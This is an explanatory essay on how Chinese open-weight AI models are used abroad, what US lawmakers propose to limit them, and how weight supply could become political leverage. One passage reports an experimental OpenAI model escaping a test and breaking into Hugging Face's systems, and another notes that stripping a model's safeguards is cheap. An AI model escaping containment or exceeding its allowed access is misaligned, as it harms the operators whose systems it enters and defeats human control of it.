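Even some national AI projects depend on Chinese weights. In March 2026 the Japanese online retailer Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, the government's AI programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Geniac also helped pay for a model that the Japanese lab Abeja built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen.

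Several American companies use Chinese models. Anysphere, which develops Cursor, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Inc. Russia reports that DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler tasks.

Coinbase made GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default models for its engineers in June. It runs the weights on its own servers, so its code and questions don't go to China, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. The new models helped halve its AI spending, but so did two other changes described in The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models*. Coinbase began automatically sending each request to a suitable model, and it raised the share of requests that could reuse stored work from 5% to 60%.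 It would keep much of that saving without any Chinese model.

Price comparisons need similar care because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the House committees' findings that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's list prices are a fifth of those for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The saving per task can be much smaller than the difference in token prices, as it was with K3 in July.

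### How much Americans use them

In August 2026, open-weight models received 60% of the tokens that American users sent through OpenRouter, and most of those models were Chinese. The House committees think such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter doesn't record what companies run on their own computers. The figures could also overstate it, because OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and prices, and its data leaves out customers such as a bank with a direct contract with Anthropic.

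Visits to chatbot websites show nearly the opposite. RAND (2026) found that American models received about 93% of visits to the main language-model sites worldwide in August 2025. That figure is over a year old, and it doesn't count the use of Chinese models inside other companies' products, such as Airbnb's customer service, which uses Alibaba's models.

In April the House chairmen wrote that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The 30% figure closely resembles one from a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) describes the study's figure as the highest share that open Chinese models reached in some weeks of 2025. If the chairmen's figure comes from the same study, they presented a weekly peak as a year-end average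 and probably treated one service's traffic as global usage.

### The 80% that is not 80% of start-ups

The best-known statistic on this subject is usually misquoted. Thorbecke correctly reports a rough estimate by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI are using Chinese models. Luong, writing for a congressional commission, changed this to 80% of all American start-ups. Guancha then attributed the larger claim to the commission itself.

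In July, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. If half of all start-ups used open models and 80% of those chose Chinese ones, 40% of all start-ups would be using Chinese models. This figure is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different groups of companies, and a start-up may use a Chinese model for one minor feature.

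### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

Suppose Chinese labs publish their last weights when their best model is six months behind the closed frontier, which was Thorbecke's estimate for open models in April. Suppose also that the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch's index and that METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. If the best closed model starts with a time horizon of 27 hours, the last open Chinese model, six months behind, has one of 8.5 hours.

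| Time since the last release | Months behind | Points behind on Epoch's index | Best closed model's time horizon | Frozen model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 27 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 6 months | 12 | 14 | 86 hours | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 18 | 21 | 272 hours | 8.5 hours |

After a year, the best closed model could do tasks that take a skilled person almost seven working weeks, while the frozen model would still be limited to tasks that take about one day, a 32-fold difference. If the starting lag were four months instead of six, the difference would be about 22-fold. Nobody knows whether the current pace will last another year, and the difference would be smaller if it slowed.

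The stop would cause only part of the gap. If releases continued at the same pace, users would still be six months behind after a year, with a downloadable model that had a time horizon of about 86 hours. The stop would therefore reduce the time horizon available to them by a factor of ten. The remaining factor of about three is the gap users already accept by not using the best closed model.

For many users, the frozen model would be good enough for some time. A model that answers questions about refunds would still answer them just as well after better models came out. Rakuten chose a base model that DeepSeek had first published 15 months earlier, although it may have used a later update. Cursor has less time, because its customers can easily switch to a coding tool with a better model. Anysphere could keep selling Composer 2 but would need a different base model to build a competitive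 successor. SpaceX, which was set to buy Anysphere in July, might be able to provide one through xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Support would also decline. If someone found a new way to trick Kimi K3.1 Pro into leaking data, Moonshot might not publish a corrected version. Users could write their own filters or fine-tune the model, and volunteers would probably help with the most popular models. Hosting companies would drop the old models as customers left, and chipmakers would have less reason to optimize them for new chips. A hospital that now rents a private copy might have to buy hardware to run it or change models.

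Users could also move to American or European open-weight models. These are weaker than K3.1 Pro on most tests, but they would keep improving, while K3.1 Pro would not.

### American limits on Chinese models

If Chinese labs stopped releasing weights, users could keep the copies they already have, whereas an American ban could force companies to delete theirs. But a ban would apply mainly to the United States, so Rakuten, in Japan, could carry on as before.

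The congressional inquiry began on 29 April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said Chinese AI companies could give the Chinese government data collected from the two firms. That is a real risk with a service run from China, but a model running on American servers doesn't normally send data to its developer. Airbnb replied that most of its AI activity used American models and that it ran its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

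In July the committees sent similar questions to DoorDash. In their letter, they acknowledged that Chinese models can perform well, cost less and allow more customisation, and said the government should also strengthen American open-weight alternatives (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

The inquiry's report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, penalises none of the three companies. It makes 12 recommendations, which include:

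- banning Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts;
- removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them.

Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek's technology under a Department of Homeland Security order, and the chairmen want to extend that restriction to other Chinese developers.

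The contracting rule could affect many more companies than those that sell AI to the government. A software firm with one federal contract might have to find out whether its programmers use Composer 2, and whether Composer 2 still counts as Chinese after Anysphere's additional training. Some firms would probably drop Chinese models to avoid the question, while others might not know they had any. Rakuten's case shows that a model's name doesn't always reveal its base, and the committee itself says tracing adapted copies is much harder than finding a piece of equipment.

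The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison exaggerates how hard the models would be to replace. The committee estimates that replacing a model's derivatives can take months, but the work doesn't involve removing equipment from cell towers. Coinbase, which already chooses a model for each request, could probably switch its routine work quickly. A company that had fine-tuned Qwen on years of its own records could need months, because it would have to repeat the training on another base model and test the result.

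A general ban looks unlikely for now. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech because the weights are freely available online. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought procurement rules and published findings on security risks would be more workable. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the government had not imposed a general ban or added any Chinese lab to the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distillation. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, but Coinbase still uses its weights.

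Congress has considered two other approaches. A House bill in April would have had the government identify companies that copy American models and consider sanctions against them, with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as possible targets, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Another bill, which moved forward in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

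### How supply could become leverage

A company that provides a model through an API can cut off a customer or a country within hours and restore the service when it gets what it wants. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how suddenly access can end. If Beijing wanted to pressure Japan, a Japanese bank that used Qwen through Alibaba's API could lose it the same day, while a bank that had downloaded Qwen could keep using it and spend months looking for a replacement.

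To deny Japan the next Qwen as well, Beijing would have to keep the weights private. If it supplied them to other countries, it would have to trust those countries not to share the files.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) could become a channel for that kind of private supply. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, with the UN secretary-general present. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the organisation as part of China's effort to set the rules for using AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* compares it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, except that WAICO would offer access to models instead of loans. But WAICO can't withhold published weights from a country that displeases it, as a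 bank can withhold its next loan, because its members and everyone else already have them.

WAICO's founding announcement emphasised wider access to AI but did not explicitly commit China to open models, as CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* points out. If the best models were closed, WAICO members could get API access, private copies or early versions that other countries couldn't. There is no evidence so far that WAICO has rationed access to any model.

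China can also gain leverage from the products and services sold alongside an open model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the rest of the technology, as Huawei's telecoms business did. A ministry that runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud, with Alibaba's engineers maintaining it, depends on Alibaba almost as much as an API customer does. It could move the weights to another cloud only if it had staff who knew how. Moonshot's contracts with hosting companies could also give China leverage, because a large host that lost its contract would lose the right to sell K3.1 Pro even though it still had the files.

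The House committee argues that this dependence is intentional. It cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The Chinese government has also called for an open-source ecosystem with international influence. These statements are good evidence that people in China have thought about leverage, but weaker evidence that the labs release their weights to gain it, since the labs also have commercial reasons to do so.

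A downloaded model can also carry political influence, even if nobody threatens to cut off the supply. In their April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen said federal tests had found that leading Chinese models repeated Communist Party narratives far more often than American ones. Users who notice this can train some of it out. It hardly matters in a model that writes software tests, but it matters more in one used by a school or a news service. Stopping new releases would not affect the copies already in use.

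### The case for and against keeping the supply

Privacy is the hardest benefit to replace with an API. A company can negotiate a lower price with a closed lab, but it still has to send its data out and accept the lab's rules on what the model may do. Hugging Face ran into those rules in the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into its systems. The usual safeguards on hosted models blocked the company's forensic work, so it investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. An American open model might also have worked.

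Competition would also suffer. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion. They work at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheaper models. Some customers could not have switched without losing quality. The estimate also covers open models from all countries, so it does not measure what customers would lose without Chinese ones. Still, start-ups would lose some of the bargaining power that cheap Chinese models give them.

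Researchers could keep experimenting on old weights, which are enough for many questions about how language models work. They would have more trouble studying abilities that appear only in newer models. A university could ask a closed lab for access, but the lab could refuse or limit the tests. The loss would affect research quickly, because Chinese models were already the most common choice in papers that relied on one open-weight family.

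But a stop would also keep the weights of more dangerous future models away from criminals. The House committee reports that in September an American lab found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committee, removing such a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. Criminals would keep the models they already have, so the benefit would depend on how much more dangerous the unpublished models were and whether labs outside China published similar ones.

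Relying less on China mainly benefits the United States. For Singapore or Japan, the alternative to Chinese weights would often be an American API, which Washington can restrict. A government in that position might reasonably prefer an old Qwen model that nobody can switch off to a much better American one, at least for essential services. It could also use the American model for demanding work and keep the Chinese weights as a backup.

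Better American open-weight models would reduce reliance on China without taking the choice away from users. The House committees propose a national programme to build them, with public computing, shared testing and government purchases. They also want to give the developers lawful access to the best American models for training. Uren supports the plan but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist giving that access, because it would help competitors distill their models.
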